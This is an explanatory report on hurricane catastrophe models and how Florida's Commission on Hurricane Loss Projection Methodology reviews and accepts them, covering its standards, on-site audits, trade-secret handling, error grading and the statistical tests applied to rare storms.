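# Certification of catastrophe models by insurance regulators, and whether AI risk models could be certified in a similar way

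## What is a catastrophe model, and why would a regulator certify one?

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that estimates what hurricanes, earthquakes, wildfires and other disasters would cost the insurers of a given set of buildings. Insurers need these models because the worst disasters may strike a particular place once a century or less often, so claims records include too few of them to give a reliable average. The first models date from the late 1980s, and American insurers widely adopted them after Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992.

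Governments take an interest in catastrophe models because the results affect how much households pay for cover and whether insurers can still pay claims after a disaster. US states regulate insurance, and a few of them examine catastrophe models before insurers may use them to set premiums. Florida created a standing panel for this in 1995, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (the Florida Commission), and its procedure is the best documented. People who assess artificial intelligence have a related problem, because they want to know how likely an AI system is to contribute to a kind of catastrophe that has little or no record.

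### From a simulated storm to an insured loss

State insurance regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC's *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024), a draft guide for state regulators' staff, divides a catastrophe model into four parts.

The first part is a catalogue of simulated events. Modellers use the historical record and the physics of the hazard to generate a large set of storms that have not happened but could. Each storm has a path, a strength and a yearly rate, where a rate of 0.01 means one such storm per hundred years on average. The model also calculates each storm's footprint, which for a hurricane is the wind speed at every place it passes.

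The model next takes in the location, construction material, age, height and replacement cost of each insured building. Insurers supply this data, often with gaps that the model fills with default assumptions. A sound model can therefore give a poor answer if, for example, someone enters a postal code instead of a street address.

The third part is a set of vulnerability functions, which convert the strength of the hazard into expected damage for each type of building. A wood-frame house with an old roof has a different function from a new masonry house with shutters. The last part applies the policy's deductibles and limits, and any reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves).

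As an example with invented but plausible numbers, suppose a house worth $300,000 is in the path of one simulated hurricane. The storm's footprint gives a wind speed of 120 miles per hour at the house. The vulnerability function for that type of house gives average damage of 20% at that speed, or $60,000. With a deductible of $6,000, the insurer pays about $54,000. (Real models use a spread of possible damage around the average. Because some houses would suffer less damage than the deductible, the expected payment is a little higher.) The model repeats this for every insured building and adds up the payments to get the insurer's loss from that storm. It then moves on to the next storm in the catalogue.

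### The average and the tail

The result is a long list of storms, each with a rate and a loss, and insurers draw two main figures from it.

One output of a catastrophe model is the average yearly loss, which is the sum of each storm's rate multiplied by its loss. Dividing this by the amount of insured property gives the loss cost, the expected yearly loss for a given amount of cover and the starting point for a premium. Another output is the probable maximum loss, which an insurer would exceed in a year with some stated small probability, such as 1 in 100. Despite the name, losses can be larger. A 1-in-100 loss also doesn't occur at regular hundred-year intervals, and the NAIC warns that two could occur in consecutive years.

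A toy catalogue with three storms shows how differently the two figures behave. Losses are in millions of dollars.

| Storm | Yearly rate | Loss | Rate × loss | Yearly rate of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.126 |
| Severe | 0.02 | 100 | 2.0 | 0.026 |
| Extreme | 0.006 | 400 | 2.4 | 0.006 |

The average yearly loss is 1.0 + 2.0 + 2.4 = 5.4. If the insurer covers $2 billion of property, the loss cost is $2.70 per $1,000. The probable maximum loss is the first loss, reading the last column from the bottom up, whose rate reaches the chosen level. The 1-in-100 level is 0.01. The extreme storm's rate is only 0.006, but adding the severe storm brings the rate to 0.026, so the 1-in-100 loss is 100. The 1-in-200 level is 0.005, which the extreme storm reaches by itself, so the 1-in-200 loss is 400. This method treats the rate as the yearly probability,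 since the two are nearly equal at rates this small, and it uses the largest single storm of the year, not the year's total.

Now suppose the modellers had the extreme storm's rate wrong and it is really 0.003. The storm's contribution to the average yearly loss halves from 2.4 to 1.2, which lowers that average by 22%, to 4.2. The 1-in-100 loss does not change. But because the storm's rate is now below 0.005, the 1-in-200 loss falls by 75%, from 400 to 100.

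The cliff is partly an artefact of having only three storms. A real catalogue gives a smooth curve and a gentler, though still large, effect. For instance, if the rate of storms above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, halving the rates of all the large storms halves the 1-in-200 loss.

The historical record can't settle whether the right rate for the extreme storm is 0.006 or 0.003, at least not soon. A century of perfect observation would contain no extreme storm about 55% of the time if the rate were 0.006, and about 74% of the time if it were 0.003. A century without an extreme storm is therefore weak evidence for the lower rate, and a century with a single one is about equally weak evidence for the higher rate. The same check works tolerably well for the moderate storm, because a century should bring about ten of them at a rate of 0.10 and about five at a rate of 0.05.

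The real record of the worst storms is not much better than the toy one. *Pricing the Hurricane Peril* (1998), by the actuary David Chernick, counts 176 hurricane landfalls on the US Gulf and Atlantic coasts from 1899 to 1996. Two were in category 5, the strongest class: one in Florida in 1935 and Camille in Mississippi in 1969. Meteorologists later moved Andrew up from category 4 to category 5, which raised the count from two to three. Simulating ten thousand years of weather does not solve this problem, because the simulation is only as accurate as the rates put into it, and for the worst storms those rates come from a handful of cases plus scientific judgement.

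### How insurers priced hurricanes before Andrew

Before the 1990s, most insurers averaged their past claims instead of simulating catastrophes. Chernick traced the practice through the actuarial literature and found insurers using ten years of claims for windstorm cover in 1959. By 1974 the standard base for homeowners' policies was five years, and actuaries advised removing any catastrophe that fell within those years and adding an average over at least twenty. ISO, an industry ratemaking body, later refined this with its "excess wind procedure", which split wind losses into an ordinary part and an excess part, and estimated the excess part from a longer period and from neighbouring states. Writers on the subject repeatedly warned that even these periods were too short, but did not solve the problem. As late as 1990, *Pricing the Catastrophe Exposure in Homeowners Ratemaking* proposed another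 method based on claims history, and opened by remarking on how little literature there was.

Even thirty years of data, more than most insurers used, can badly misstate how often hurricanes strike. By Chernick's count, Texas had 32 hurricane landfalls in 97 years, or about 0.33 a year. An actuary who looked only at 1920 to 1949 would have seen 0.43 a year, about 31% too high, and one who looked only at 1950 to 1979 would have seen 0.20, about 39% too low.

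Insurers' past claims also came from a time when there were fewer buildings on the coast. *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998) reports that the value of insured coastal property in the state rose from $333 billion in 1980 to $872 billion in 1993. Hurricanes had also been relatively scarce during the 1970s and 1980s, so loss estimates based on claims from those decades were too low for both reasons.

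### What Andrew revealed

Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami on August 24, 1992, and caused about $15.5 billion of insured losses. Many weather experts had believed that the worst possible US hurricane would cost insurers less than $10 billion, according to the rating agency A. M. Best, as cited by Lecomte and Gahagan. The industry seems to have assumed an even lower limit. One participant later told Insurance & Technology that people had believed losses could not exceed $7 billion, and that they took about nine months to accept estimates as high as $13 billion.

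Catastrophe modellers produced that $13 billion estimate soon after landfall, and insurers who relied on their own claims history did not believe it. It was about a sixth too low, but far closer than anything the claims history suggested, and the episode did more than any argument to sell the models. The modellers already knew roughly where the storm had gone and how strong it was, so a good estimate is evidence for the property data and the vulnerability functions, but not for how often the model expects such a storm to arrive, which is the number that the toy example depended on.

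The vulnerability functions also needed correcting. Investigators found that builders had ignored building codes, that some structural designs were faulty, and that shortages of materials and tradesmen had pushed up the cost of repairs. Insurers revised their damage estimates to account for these findings.

Nine insurers became insolvent as a direct result of the storm. Eight of them were small Florida companies, none with more than $4.4 million of surplus (assets minus liabilities). A tenth failed because the state's guaranty fund, which pays the claims of failed insurers, charged the surviving insurers for the cost. By other counts, the total was eleven. By early 1993, 39 companies had told the state that they meant to cancel or not renew 844,433 policies. Lecomte and Gahagan say one reason was that insurers had run the new models and found that they had far more at stake in Florida than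 they had realised.

### The department, the models and the 1995 law

Florida insurers must file their rates with the state, which can refuse a rate that is excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The Florida Senate's *Review of Alternatives to Property and Casualty Insurance Rate Regulation in Florida* (2000) defines a rate as excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high profit for the risk involved, and as inadequate if, together with investment income, it is clearly insufficient to cover projected losses and expenses. A rate is unfairly discriminatory if price differences between customers do not reasonably reflect differences in their expected losses and expenses. All three tests depend on a forecast of losses, and after Hurricane Andrew insurers wanted to use models to make that forecast.

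The state's Department of Insurance resisted. The Florida Commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) lists referral after a rejection by the department as one of the ways models first reached the commission. The department's reasons at the time are harder to document. The best guide is a set of objections that Senate staff collected in 2000, five years after the law, when the department was still critical of models in premium filings. One objection was that modelling companies treated many of their assumptions as trade secrets, so the regulator could not judge whether the results were accurate. Another was that different models gave very different results. For a 1-in-100-year storm, one company's model put the probable maximum loss at $23 billion and another's at $83 billion.

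Insurers replied that the old averaging method was worse, and that the models had exposed large errors in rates that everyone had accepted for decades. They said private companies needed secrecy to protect the millions they spent on development, and that regulators could see the details if they agreed to keep them confidential. Almost all the investors who backed hurricane cover relied on models, so a state that rejected the models might have more trouble attracting their money.

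Individual rate filings were a poor place to settle this dispute. An insurance department seldom has a meteorologist, a structural engineer and a statistician available, and every filing would reopen the same technical argument. In 1995, the Florida legislature moved the argument to a panel of experts, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, under section 627.0628 of the Florida Statutes. The legislature's stated purposes were "to resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals" and to keep improving the methods behind household premiums. The panel adopted its first standards for computer models in June 1996. It judges the model, and the state insurance regulator makes the final decision on the rate.

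Florida took longer to settle how much weight the panel's judgement should carry. Under the original act, its findings bound the department except in certain circumstances. A year later the legislature weakened this by making findings and accepted models only admissible and relevant when the department considered a filing. In 1997, after three models had been through the review, it was still unclear how far the department would approve rates that relied on them. The present statute is stricter, requiring insurers to use methods that the Florida Commission has found accurate or reliable and forbidding them to adjust those methods.

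Certified models also disagreed with each other. The $23 billion and $83 billion figures both came from models that had met the Florida Commission's standards.

### Fair premiums and sufficient capital

That spread was in the probable maximum loss, but the 1995 law was mainly about premiums, and the Florida Commission added probable maximum loss to its mission statement only in 2009. To judge whether a premium is fair, a regulator needs the loss cost, usually for a particular kind of house in a particular area. Judging whether an insurer has enough capital, the money it holds to absorb a terrible year, requires the far end of the curve for everything the company insures. Solvency rules are therefore based on that part of the curve. For example, the capital formula that US states use takes the 1-in-100 probable maximum loss for hurricanes and earthquakes.

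Florida's insurance department required insurers that wanted to take over policies from the state's insurers of last resort to use hurricane models to show that they had enough surplus and reinsurance, according to Florida Senate staff. Yet it criticised reliance on the same models in premiums. The arithmetic above would suggest the reverse, since capital needs depend on the tail, which nobody can check, while premiums depend mainly on the average, which is much more reliable. The department's position makes more sense given who is harmed when a model overstates losses. Households overpay every year, whereas an insurer that holds too much capital is still in business after the storm. Insurers, by contrast, are tempted to favour a model with a high average, which supports a higher premium, and a low tail, which ties up less money.

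The two questions are connected. In the toy catalogue, the extreme storm accounts for 2.4 of the 5.4 average loss, so 44% of the expected loss depends on the rate that is hardest to verify. Insurers also buy reinsurance against extreme losses and pass its cost on to their customers, so an error in the probable maximum loss affects the premium too.

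## How does the Florida Commission decide whether a hurricane model is acceptable?

To be accepted, a hurricane model must meet all 38 of the Florida Commission's written standards. If it does, the chair sends the modelling organisation a letter confirming that a named version of its software is acceptable for projecting loss costs and probable maximum losses. The review takes six to eight months, and the acceptance lasts a little over two years. The Commission revises the standards every odd-numbered year and adopted the current set on October 28, 2025.

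### What acceptance means for insurers

The Florida Statutes forbid insurers to adjust an accepted model. For example, an insurer that believes a model exaggerates the damage to its customers' newer roofs cannot reduce the result by 10%. It has to use the result unchanged or switch to another accepted model. According to Insurance Journal, a 2023 state law also lets property insurers average two or more accepted models, where previously they had to choose one.

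The ban on adjustment stops an insurer from tuning a model towards the premium it wants, but the insurer can still pick whichever accepted model already gives that premium. The state's Office of Insurance Regulation can object that an insurer applied a model wrongly, but the statute requires a preponderance of the evidence to show it.

The law also requires the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state fund that reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses, to base its premiums on accepted methods "to the extent feasible". Since 2022 the Florida Commission has helped the regulator choose the hurricanes for an annual stress test of insurers.

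Companies have little recourse outside the Florida Commission, and a modelling organisation that loses a vote appeals to the same panel. The legislature exempted the Commission's standards and procedures from Florida's administrative procedure law (chapter 120), under which companies can normally challenge a state agency's rules before an independent judge.

### Who votes

The statute provides for twelve unpaid members. Six hold their seats through other posts:

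- the state's insurance consumer advocate
- the official who runs the Catastrophe Fund
- the head of Citizens Property Insurance Corporation, the state-backed insurer of last resort
- the director of emergency management
- an actuary from the Catastrophe Fund's advisory council
- an actuary from the Office of Insurance Regulation

The governor appoints a structural engineer. The state's chief financial officer appoints the other five, who are an actuary from a large home insurer and four university experts in insurance finance, statistics, computer system design and hurricane meteorology.

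All five seats that the chief financial officer fills are empty. The Florida Commission's *Commission Members* (2025), dated January 30, still listed a statistician as chair, an insurer's actuary as vice chair and a professor of insurance finance in these seats. All five were vacant in the Commission's lists of May 22, 2025 and August 25, 2026. This is probably because these members' terms end with the term of the officer who appointed them, and Jimmy Patronis, then chief financial officer, left office in the spring of 2025.

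The Florida Commission has seven members left, exactly the number needed for a quorum, so it can vote on a model only if all seven attend, in person or remotely. Four votes are then enough to decide. The Commission already had just seven members when it accepted the current models in June 2025, and none of them was a meteorologist, statistician or computer scientist.

The table sets the six groups of standards beside the seats that match them.

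| Group | Standards | Main subjects | Matching seat, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 4 | Scope of the model, staff qualifications, use of AI, editing | No specific seat |
| Meteorological | 6 | Past hurricanes, features of simulated storms, wind fields | Vacant |
| Statistical | 6 | Fit to data, sensitivity and uncertainty analysis, known losses | Vacant |
| Vulnerability | 4 | Damage to buildings and contents, effect of protective features | Filled (structural engineer) |
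| Actuarial | 8 | Insured property, deductibles, loss costs, probable maximum losses | Two of three actuaries in place |
| Computer/information | 10 | Documentation, code, testing, security | Vacant |

The commissioners include no specialist in the fields covered by 22 of the 38 standards. The Florida Commission does have specialists on its Professional Team, a group of outside experts who examine each model at the modelling organisation's premises. In November 2025 the team had three meteorologists and two experts each in statistics, computing, actuarial science and building vulnerability. The team reports whether, in its opinion, a model complies with each standard. However, the rules limit the team to verifying information and making observations, and leave the commissioners to judge whether the model is appropriate. Because so few commissioners are specialists, they probably rely on the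 team's reports more than the legislature intended when they vote.

Several panel members also have an interest in the outcome. Citizens and the Catastrophe Fund, for example, both use hurricane models. The Florida Commission regards such general conflicts as inherent in appointing experts, and excludes a member from voting only when the member, or a relative or business associate, stands to gain or lose directly.

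### One standard, layer by layer

Each standard has a short requirement, a statement of its purpose and a list of relevant forms. Most also have disclosures, which the modelling organisation answers publicly in writing. Audit items list what the Professional Team should examine on site. The commissioners vote on whether the model meets the requirement, using the forms, disclosures and audit as evidence.

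For example, the first standard, G-1, has the stated purpose of giving a high-level view of the model, and it has four requirements. The model must project accurate and reliable losses from hurricane damage to insured homes (the Florida Commission defines "accurate" largely as meeting its standards). The organisation must have a documented process for keeping its data and code consistent with its documents and the scientific literature. The organisation's software must meet the computer standards, and it must justify the age of the data and research it uses.

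G-1 has six disclosures, and the most revealing concerns changes since the last accepted version. The organisation has to report how much the statewide average loss cost moved because of all its changes together and because of each changed component, with colour-coded county maps. Suppose a modeller revises its storm rates, which raises loss costs by 6%, and its vulnerability functions, which lowers them by 5%. The combined change is less than 1%, but the breakdown shows two large revisions that cancel out across the state and may not in a particular county. The organisation must run both versions on the same insured property, taken from the Catastrophe Fund's 2023 data, so that new construction doesn't affect the comparison.

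Most of G-1's audit items extend the same check. If the organisation changes the model after filing, the Professional Team compares the original submission with the revised one and any versions in between. Twelve forms are relevant to the standard, including tables of loss costs by ZIP code and of probable maximum losses for Florida. In one of the forms, a qualified expert certifies that the model meets the general standards and that nobody has influenced the expert's opinion. The organisation needs a new signature on this form each time it modifies the model.

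Every group of standards has a certificate like this, and the vulnerability certificate requires a professional engineer licensed in Florida. For a seventh certificate, under standard G-4, someone with experience of technical documents must certify that the submission is "editorially correct". This matters because contradictory or unclear material can delay a review.

### The new standards on artificial intelligence

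The 2025 edition has three new standards, two of which concern modelling organisations' use of AI. One of these, G-3, covers AI in the meteorological, vulnerability and actuarial parts of a model. An organisation must document its AI policy as far as it affects Florida loss projections, and state whether it uses in-house, proprietary or open-source systems. For each use, it must document how it collected data, trained and ran the system, and measured its effectiveness.

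CI-2 covers the use of AI in software engineering. An organisation must give the Professional Team its policy and procedures for this use at least two business days before the on-site review begins. The third new standard, CI-1, covers tracing and tracking changes to the system. For 2027, the Florida Commission plans to consider requiring tools that let a reviewer follow the links between a requirement, the code that implements it and the tests of that code.

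G-3 only requires record-keeping. It doesn't forbid any use of AI or set a minimum level of performance. This makes some sense, since an engineer who derives a vulnerability function with machine learning has to meet the same vulnerability standards as one who uses older methods. The records on training data may be the most useful. If an AI system was trained on the insurance claims that the organisation later uses to test it, the match will look better than it should, and a reviewer can't detect this without knowing what the training data included.

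The public may not learn much from G-3, though. Unlike G-1, it has no disclosures. Two of its four audit items deal with how an organisation uses AI, and both are on the list for discussion in private. The organisation must still explain in its public submission how it complies, but where trade secrets are involved, it may only need to describe in general terms what it will show the Professional Team. The first reviews under the AI standards will take place in 2027.

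### From filing to the on-site review

A modelling organisation that wants a review under the 2025 standards has to file by Monday, November 2, 2026, because the November 1 deadline falls on a Sunday. The filing includes a letter stating that the model is ready for review and a submission that answers every standard, disclosure and form. Organisations have had a year to adapt to the new standards. The chair can extend the deadline only for an emergency or unusual situation beyond an organisation's control.

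The commissioners will meet in January 2027 to review the submissions and sort the problems they find into deficiencies and issues. A deficiency is missing or inadequate documentation, such as an unanswered part of a form or too little detail about a method. The commissioners set a time limit for correcting deficiencies, and an organisation that misses it cannot be reviewed again until after the next revision of the standards. An issue is a question about how the model operates or whether its theory is sound. The organisation answers issues in person, first to the Professional Team during the on-site review and then to the commissioners before they vote.

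The on-site reviews run from January to April. The organisation gets at least two months' notice of its date, and a letter from the team listing what it wants to examine. The organisation must have ready all the claims and engineering data it has received since the last review. The person responsible for each component of the model, or a designated stand-in, must be available for questions. If the Florida Commission has accepted the model before, the team concentrates on what has changed, but it also checks selected parts that have not.

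If the team finds that the model doesn't meet a standard, it may react to a proposed correction but may not tell the organisation how to fix the problem. This keeps the team from later reviewing its own ideas. The organisation can correct some faults during the visit. For others it has seven days to request a second visit, and it must explain why each error occurred and how it will prevent similar ones. An organisation that disagrees with the team can present its case to the commissioners, or withdraw and wait for the next round.

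After each visit, the team writes a public report that lists the significant revisions to the model and any standards on which the team had to resolve a concern before it could verify compliance. The report also records disagreements among team members.

### Why the model has to run live

During the visit, the organisation runs the model in front of the Professional Team and under the Team's control. The Florida Commission explains that without a live run, an organisation could recalibrate the model "solely for producing desirable results".

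The forms in a submission are tables of numbers that the organisation produced months earlier on its own computers, and nobody can tell from a table which version of the software produced it. Many of the checks look for sensible patterns, such as lower losses for a strong house than for a weak one. An organisation could adjust a copy of its model until the tables showed the right patterns and go on selling a different version to insurers. The team can tell whether a piece of software produced the filed numbers by watching it run and comparing the results with the filing.

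If an organisation tuned its model to the Florida Commission's known tests from the start, then filed and sold that same model, reviewers can't detect the tuning from a live run. The standards are public and the forms change only gradually, so modellers know roughly what reviewers will ask. Reviewers also can't use the run to check the software that insurers will use a year later, so the Florida Commission has separate rules on changes after acceptance.

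### The vote and the appeal

The commissioners will meet to vote between May and July 2027. The modelling organisation first gives a public presentation. If the model was previously accepted, this includes an overview of no more than 20 minutes and an account of what has changed. A closed session on trade secrets follows, in which nobody may vote. When the public returns, the organisation must explain how it meets each standard, not merely assert that it does. The chair then asks the Professional Team and the commissioners for comments.

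Each commissioner votes aloud on each group of standards, for a total of at least six votes. Any commissioner can require a separate vote on a particular standard. Commissioners may abstain only if they have a direct conflict of interest. The Florida Commission rejects the whole model if any standard fails to get majority approval, so a strong wind model can't make up for poor software documentation.

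An organisation whose model is rejected has 30 days to appeal in writing, and the commissioners must hold a public meeting on the appeal within 60 days of receiving it. They first vote on whether to reconsider, and then on each disputed standard separately, giving most weight to information they had not seen before. A second rejection stands until after the next revision of the standards.

The chair's letter of acceptance specifies the version of the model, the platform (the software on which insurers run it) and the settings that insurers may use for Florida rates. The acceptance does not cover the same model run with other settings.

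### How the Florida Commission handles secrets

Florida's open-meetings law lets rival modellers attend the commissioners' meetings or read the transcripts, so modelling organisations were unwilling to explain their methods there. The Professional Team was one solution, since its members can study a model privately. In 2005 the legislature added another by exempting hurricane models' trade secrets from the public-records and open-meetings laws, so that the commissioners could examine the secrets too. It later required the Florida Commission to record all closed sessions, and in 2019 it made the exemptions permanent.

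Much of a submission is still public, and the Florida Commission posts the final version for each accepted model on its website. Anyone can look up a model's loss costs by ZIP code and compare them with another model's. The disclosures describe the model's methods, but modelers don't have to include trade secrets.

A modelling organisation may keep four forms secret. Two cover the effect of protective features such as stronger roofs, a third covers whether losses vary sensibly with risk, and the fourth compares the model with actual claims from Citizens, the state-backed insurer. Organisations must publish some other comparisons with real losses, but outsiders may be unable to see how a model compares with Citizens' claims.

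Several rules protect the organisation's trade secrets. In the closed session, the organisation hands out 18 numbered copies of its slides and collects them and any notes before anyone leaves the room. Team members have to delete secret files from their computers and empty the recycle bin. The organisation can remove anything it considers a trade secret from the team's report. If the team disagrees, the deleted passage goes into an envelope that is sealed and signed across the seal, and the commissioners read it in the closed session.

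Team members may not discuss an organisation's secrets with commissioners. They attend the closed session mainly to confirm that the organisation tells the commissioners what it told the team. The commissioners have to put their questions to the organisation, which has an incentive to present its model well. The vacancies make this harder, because a statistician on the panel would know what to ask. A commissioner can ask to join an on-site review, but only as an observer, with separate meetings for questions. Organisations also leave out of the closed session anything that their contracts with third parties forbid them to disclose.

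To protect competition, commissioners who raise an issue with one organisation's model can't require that organisation to publish documents that its rivals don't have to publish. If they think the issue needs public documentation, they have to add it to the disclosures that every organisation answers. This is fair to the companies and has probably made them more willing to submit their models. But a weakness peculiar to one model may never appear in the public disclosures, because the Florida Commission would have to question every modeller about it.

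### Errors and updates after acceptance

An accepted model must stay exactly as the commissioners approved it. If an organisation finds any difference between the approved model and the one its clients use, it must notify the Florida Commission without delay. The chair and at least three members of the Professional Team then check the organisation's account of the effect. The Florida Commission grades differences by how much they change the results.

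| Grade | Effect on results | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | No loss cost or probable maximum loss changes | The organisation documents the difference, and the acceptance continues |
| Type II | Loss costs change by no more than 1% in any ZIP code, and probable maximum losses stay the same when rounded to three significant digits | The organisation has 14 days to revise the model, or the Florida Commission suspends it |
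| Type III | Any result changes by more than Type II allows | Immediate suspension, and withdrawal if the organisation does not revise the model within 60 days |

Suppose the loss cost in one ZIP code is $2.70 per $1,000. A correction to $2.72 changes it by about 0.7% and falls under Type II. A correction to $2.75 changes it by nearly 2%, so it falls under Type III and leads to suspension, even if no other ZIP code is affected. The limit for probable maximum losses is tighter. A change from $63.42 billion to $63.47 billion is less than 0.1%, but it falls under Type III because the rounded figure goes from $63.4 billion to $63.5 billion.

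The Florida Commission reviews each model independently and doesn't require it to agree with the others, so it could accept two models in 2000 whose 1-in-100-year losses differed more than threefold. But a shift of 2% in a single ZIP code is now enough to suspend a model, because the grading is meant to ensure that insurers use the same software that reviewers examined. Even a small unexplained change can mean that the software is no longer the same.

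The system's weak point is that it depends largely on organisations reporting their own errors. An organisation that hasn't looked for errors keeps its acceptance, but one that reports a Type III error loses it on the day the notice arrives. Its customers could suffer too, because the statute lets insurers keep using a model for 120 days after its acceptance expires but makes no such provision for suspension. The next on-site review may find an error the organisation has missed, but that review can be two years away.

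Planned updates that do not change the Florida results follow a simpler procedure. The organisation certifies that the results are unchanged, and the chair consults members of the Professional Team and confirms the acceptance in writing. Updates to ZIP code boundaries can change loss costs, so the organisation must show that any change of more than 1% follows logically from the new boundaries.

Moody's, one of the largest modelling companies, has often used the procedure for platform updates. On June 26, 2025, the Florida Commission answered a request that Moody's had made six days earlier. By August 12, 2026, the Florida Commission's *Models Currently Determined Acceptable under the 2023 Hurricane Standards* listed twelve such updates from Moody's, all running the same build of its hurricane model. An organisation may release a platform update up to 60 days before the chair's letter arrives.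 A full review each time would be unworkable for software that changes almost monthly, but the lighter procedure relies on the organisation being right that the Florida results have not changed.

### The 2025 round and the next one

The Commission accepted models from six organisations under the 2023 standards: Cotality (formerly CoreLogic), Florida International University, Impact Forecasting, Karen Clark & Company, Moody's and Verisk. The university's model is public and funded by the state. The commissioners accepted two models a day from June 11 to June 13, 2025. That left about half a day for each model, including the closed session, so most of the detailed scrutiny must have happened earlier, during the on-site reviews.

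Applied Research Associates is missing from the list. The Florida Commission accepted the company's model under every set of standards from 1999 to 2021, but the Commission's list of accepted models does not include a reason for the company's absence in 2025. If the company files again, it will count as a new organisation, because the Commission reserves the "existing" category for organisations with models accepted under the 2023 standards. It will have to give a longer presentation and submit the full set of sensitivity tests.

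The six current acceptances expire on November 1, 2027, but the 120-day grace period lets insurers use those models in filings until February 29, 2028. Acceptances under the 2025 standards will last until November 1, 2029. An organisation that misses the November 2026 deadline would ordinarily have to wait for the 2027 standards, with submissions due in November 2028 and votes in mid-2029. Its customers would have no accepted version for more than a year, and they could not keep using the old one in their Florida rate filings.

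## What can statistical and sensitivity tests show about storms that have not happened?

Checking a model's rate of extreme hurricanes directly would take a few thousand years of observations, so the Florida Commission relies on indirect tests. Most of them are in the six statistical standards, S-1 to S-6, and another is in actuarial standard A-8. The tests are good at catching faulty code, inconsistent results and poor estimates of ordinary damage. They are much weaker on the rare storms that largely determine probable maximum losses, because few of those storms have happened.

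### Three storms in 125 years

The Florida Commission's reference set of past hurricanes contains 75 that made landfall in Florida over 125 years. Only three were category 5: the Labor Day hurricane of 1935, Andrew in 1992 and Michael in 2018. That is an average of about one every 42 years.

If category 5 hurricanes arrive independently and at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), three storms in 125 years are compatible with any rate from about 0.005 to 0.07 a year, the exact 95% interval. A record this long would contain three or more storms only 2.5% of the time at the lowest rate, one every 200 years, and three or fewer only 2.5% of the time at the highest, one every 14 years. The highest rate is fourteen times the lowest. For all 75 hurricanes together, the same calculation gives 0.47 to 0.75 a year, a difference of only 1.6 times.

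A single storm can therefore change the estimate a lot. At the end of 2017, the record had two category 5 landfalls in 118 years. A year later, after Michael, it had three in 119, and the rate was 49% higher. Any one part of the state has even fewer landfalls on record. Southwest Florida has had six category 4 landfalls and none in category 5. But even if its true category 5 rate were 0.024 a year, the same as the average for the whole state, there would be about a 5% chance of having none in 125 years.

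Modelling organisations must nonetheless estimate losses for return periods of up to 10,000 years, eighty times the length of the record, or explain why their method can't.

### Fit to past storms

Standard S-1 requires a model's results to agree statistically with the historical data, and the organisation must justify any differences. Modellers usually fit a probability distribution to past observations, such as the number of hurricanes per year, and draw simulated storms from it. A goodness-of-fit test then gives a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the distribution were correct. Statisticians often reject a distribution when the p-value is below 0.05.

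Whether a distribution passes a statistical test can depend on a choice as small as how the data are grouped. In the Florida Commission's reference set, 74 years have no Florida landfall, 31 have one, 16 have two and 4 have three. A Poisson distribution with the same average predicts about 69, 41, 12 and 3. A chi-square test on these four groups gives a p-value of 0.11, so the distribution passes at the usual 0.05 threshold. But a common rule of thumb is that every group should have at least five predicted cases. Following it means merging the years with two and three landfalls, which lowers the p-value to 0.04, so the distribution fails.

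The Florida Commission warns that the chi-square test may not be rigorous enough. Organisations must name the tests they used, report the p-values and list the years of data behind each distribution, so a reviewer can at least question the choice.

No statistical test can check a model's category 5 rate closely, because only three such storms were observed in 125 years. A model with half the observed rate would predict 1.5 storms over that period, and if that rate were correct, three or more would still occur 19% of the time. A model with double the observed rate would predict six, and three or fewer would occur 15% of the time. A reviewer using the usual threshold would accept both models, although one predicts four times as many category 5 hurricanes as the other.

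### Enough simulated years

Simulation also adds sampling error, because a model draws its storms at random and two runs give slightly different average losses unless both are very long. The Florida Commission's Standard S-4 requires this error to be negligible in every county, meaning a standard error below 2.5% of the loss cost.

For a plain simulation, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the yearly loss divided by the square root of the number of simulated years. In the three-storm toy catalogue, the average yearly loss is $5.4 million and the standard deviation is about $34 million. Reducing the standard error to 2.5% of the average would take about 64,000 simulated years. An organisation can simulate fewer years if it uses importance sampling, which simulates severe storms more often than they occur and gives each one a smaller weight.

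The Professional Team looks specifically at Nassau County, in the far northeast of the state. The reference set has only three landfalls in northeast Florida, so a simulation probably needs more years to produce stable results there than almost anywhere else.

An organisation can always meet S-4 by buying more computing time. But meeting the standard only shows that the model's results are consistent with its own assumptions, and a longer run can't correct a wrong storm rate. Applying the same formula to 125 years of real weather gives a standard error of 57% of the average, and more computing time can't extend that record.

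### Losses from named hurricanes

Standard S-5 is the closest thing to a direct test. The model must estimate insurers' losses from past hurricanes "in an unbiased manner", so its estimates can't be consistently too high or too low. A model that overestimates losses from one storm by 20% and underestimates them from another by 20% may pass, but one that overestimates losses from every storm by 15% should not.

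The data must come from at least three insurers, including Citizens, and must cover Irma (2017), Michael (2018) and Ian (2022). The 2025 edition adds Helene and Milton (both 2024) if the data are available. The organisation compares actual and modelled losses by construction type, type of cover, county or a similar level of detail. This breakdown matters because a model can get a storm's total right while overestimating damage to wooden houses and underestimating damage to masonry ones.

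The organisation must use its own model to generate the winds for its damage calculation, rather than a published map of a hurricane's winds, and the settings for each storm must be the same ones that it uses elsewhere in the submission. S-5 therefore tests the wind and vulnerability parts of a model together, and with thousands of claims per storm it can be demanding. The organisation still has some freedom in choosing the settings, because measurements of a real hurricane leave room for argument about its exact size and strength.

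The test provides no evidence on how often such storms occur. It also covers only part of the state well, since none of the five hurricanes made landfall in southeast Florida, where the reference set has six category 4 landfalls and two category 5 landfalls. Michael is the only category 5 storm among the five, so it provides nearly all the claims data this standard requires on how Florida houses perform in the strongest winds.

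### The historical average

Standard S-6 requires the difference between the historical and modelled average yearly losses for the whole state to be statistically reasonable. The organisation reports both averages and a 95% confidence interval for the difference.

For the historical average, the form calls for loss costs that the organisation produces from its set of past storms and recent data on insured property. This seems to mean running the past storms through the model's own wind and vulnerability functions rather than using actual claims. Claims from old storms would be hard to use, since most of the houses in the path of the 1926 Miami hurricane no longer exist and their prices would mean little now. If the model's functions overstate all damage by 30%, both averages are 30% too high and the comparison looks just as good, so S-6 mainly tests the storm catalogue.

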